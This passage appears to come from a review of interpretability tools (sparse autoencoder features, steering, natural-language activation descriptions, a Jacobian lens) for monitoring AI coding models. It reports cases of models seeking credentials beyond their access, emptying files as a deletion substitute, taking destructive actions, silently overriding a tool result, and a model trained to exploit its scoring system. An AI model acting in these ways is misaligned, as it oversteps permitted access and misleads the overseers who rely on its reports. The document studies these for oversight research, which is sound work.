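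That threshold produces many false alarms. If 50 features each flag 1% of ordinary transcripts independently, about 40% of ordinary transcripts get at least one flag. Claude therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which, for instance, the model was only reading about the concept. People reviewed the most concerning ones.

In one flagged case, the model was making a code change that required deleting files, but a bug in the training setup had left it without a deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered doing so. The card shows the feature's top examples and promoted tokens, but reports no intervention on the feature in this episode. Anthropic takes the activity as a sign that the model represented the action as wrong. The feature might instead respond to the idea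 of breaking a rule, whether or not the model judges that it is breaking one.

Anthropic did intervene in another case. A user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it and went looking for them where it shouldn't have. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points. Anthropic sampled new continuations of this session while steering with the feature:

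- Subtracting its direction made the model stop searching and work on the task by ordinary means.
- Adding it also reduced the searching, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused.

In some other settings, adding a moderate amount of the feature increased the unwanted action, and only larger amounts led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgment of it, because the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature are all negative. The top three are "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But their cosine similarity with the feature is only 0.13, so each accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length.

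The refusals are better evidence, and they help show whether a feature for unsafe code means that the model is detecting danger or aiming for it. A feature that only promoted unsafe actions should not make the model refuse. The effect of subtraction is harder to interpret because the published comparison for this session includes no random directions.

Anthropic also ran a broader test of destructive actions, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked the model to delete. It cut off real coding sessions just before such an action, then let the model continue while steering it with many different directions. The three groups of directions with reliable effects all came from labelled contrasts, not from the SAE. Directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed led to less deliberation and more destructive actions, while those for frustration or caution had the opposite effect.

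Anthropic also had trouble explaining how training had changed the model's behaviour. A feature's causal effect often changed during training, so an increase in its activity did not mean the same thing before and after. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases or commands explained more. OpenAI's before-and-after comparison covered a much shorter round of training, which may be one reason it gave a clearer answer.

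Another difficulty is the number of feature activations. A 500-token reply with 50 active features per token produces 25,000, many of them about syntax. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an SAE trained on the average activation of a whole conversation turn, which would reduce the total to 50. In a test on the open model Qwen 2.5 7B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time using the averaged features, compared with 95% using the ordinary ones. Averaging would also hide which line of code activated a feature.

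Outsiders cannot repeat these analyses of GPT-4o and Claude because they don't have the models' weights, the SAEs or the internal coding sessions. The developers also chose which cases to publish. Anthropic did much of its work on early versions of Mythos Preview and warns that the final model may behave differently. Researchers can test the same methods on open models, but this would not test the findings about GPT-4o and Claude.

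### Descriptions in ordinary language

Anthropic now also uses tools that translate activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the SAE's list of features with a short text. One copy of the language model describes an activation, and a second, shortened copy reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, which explain 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

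A sentence can express things that a list of features cannot. An SAE might show that features for "variable", "largest" and "loop" are active, while a description could state that `best` holds the largest value so far. In Chalmers's terms, the description can give a proposition instead of a set of concepts.

These descriptions also often invent details about the text, although their general themes and claims that recur over several tokens are more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check important claims by other means. In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, a code tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph of SAE features supported this, as a feature for "ends in 91" was already active on the question.

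Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the two methods in an audit, in which an AI agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. SAE features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but only the descriptions reliably helped the agent find the habits' common cause. However, the network that wrote the descriptions started as a copy of the model under investigation, so the descriptions may include information already stored in that network as well as information from the activation. An SAE has much less capacity to add information in this way.

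Descriptions also take a lot of compute to generate. Each takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 100-token function would take about 50,000. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for monitoring a whole training run, where SAEs or probes might still be feasible. They have released their training code and versions for open models, so outsiders can at least test the method.

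In July 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool that requires less computation, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It finds words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes to an activation affect the final vectors of that token and the tokens after it, then averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J*. Multiplying an activation by *J* and comparing the result with the vector for every token in the vocabulary gives a ranked list of words.

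The lens's output resembles the list of tokens that an SAE feature promotes, but *J* also includes the average effect of the later layers. The lens needs no learned dictionary or labels because its units are the model's own tokens. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read code with a bug, the lens showed that the model had detected the bug. For a model trained to write malicious code, the lens's output included the word "trick".

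The lens has gaps that matter for code. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that fit in a single token, which excludes "most-wanted holder", and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. Anthropic also found that a model still writes fluently and grammatically without the representations the lens identifies, so much of the routine work of producing valid syntax may not appear in the lens. Averaging over prompts could also hide pointer-like representations, because their effects on individual words vary between programs.
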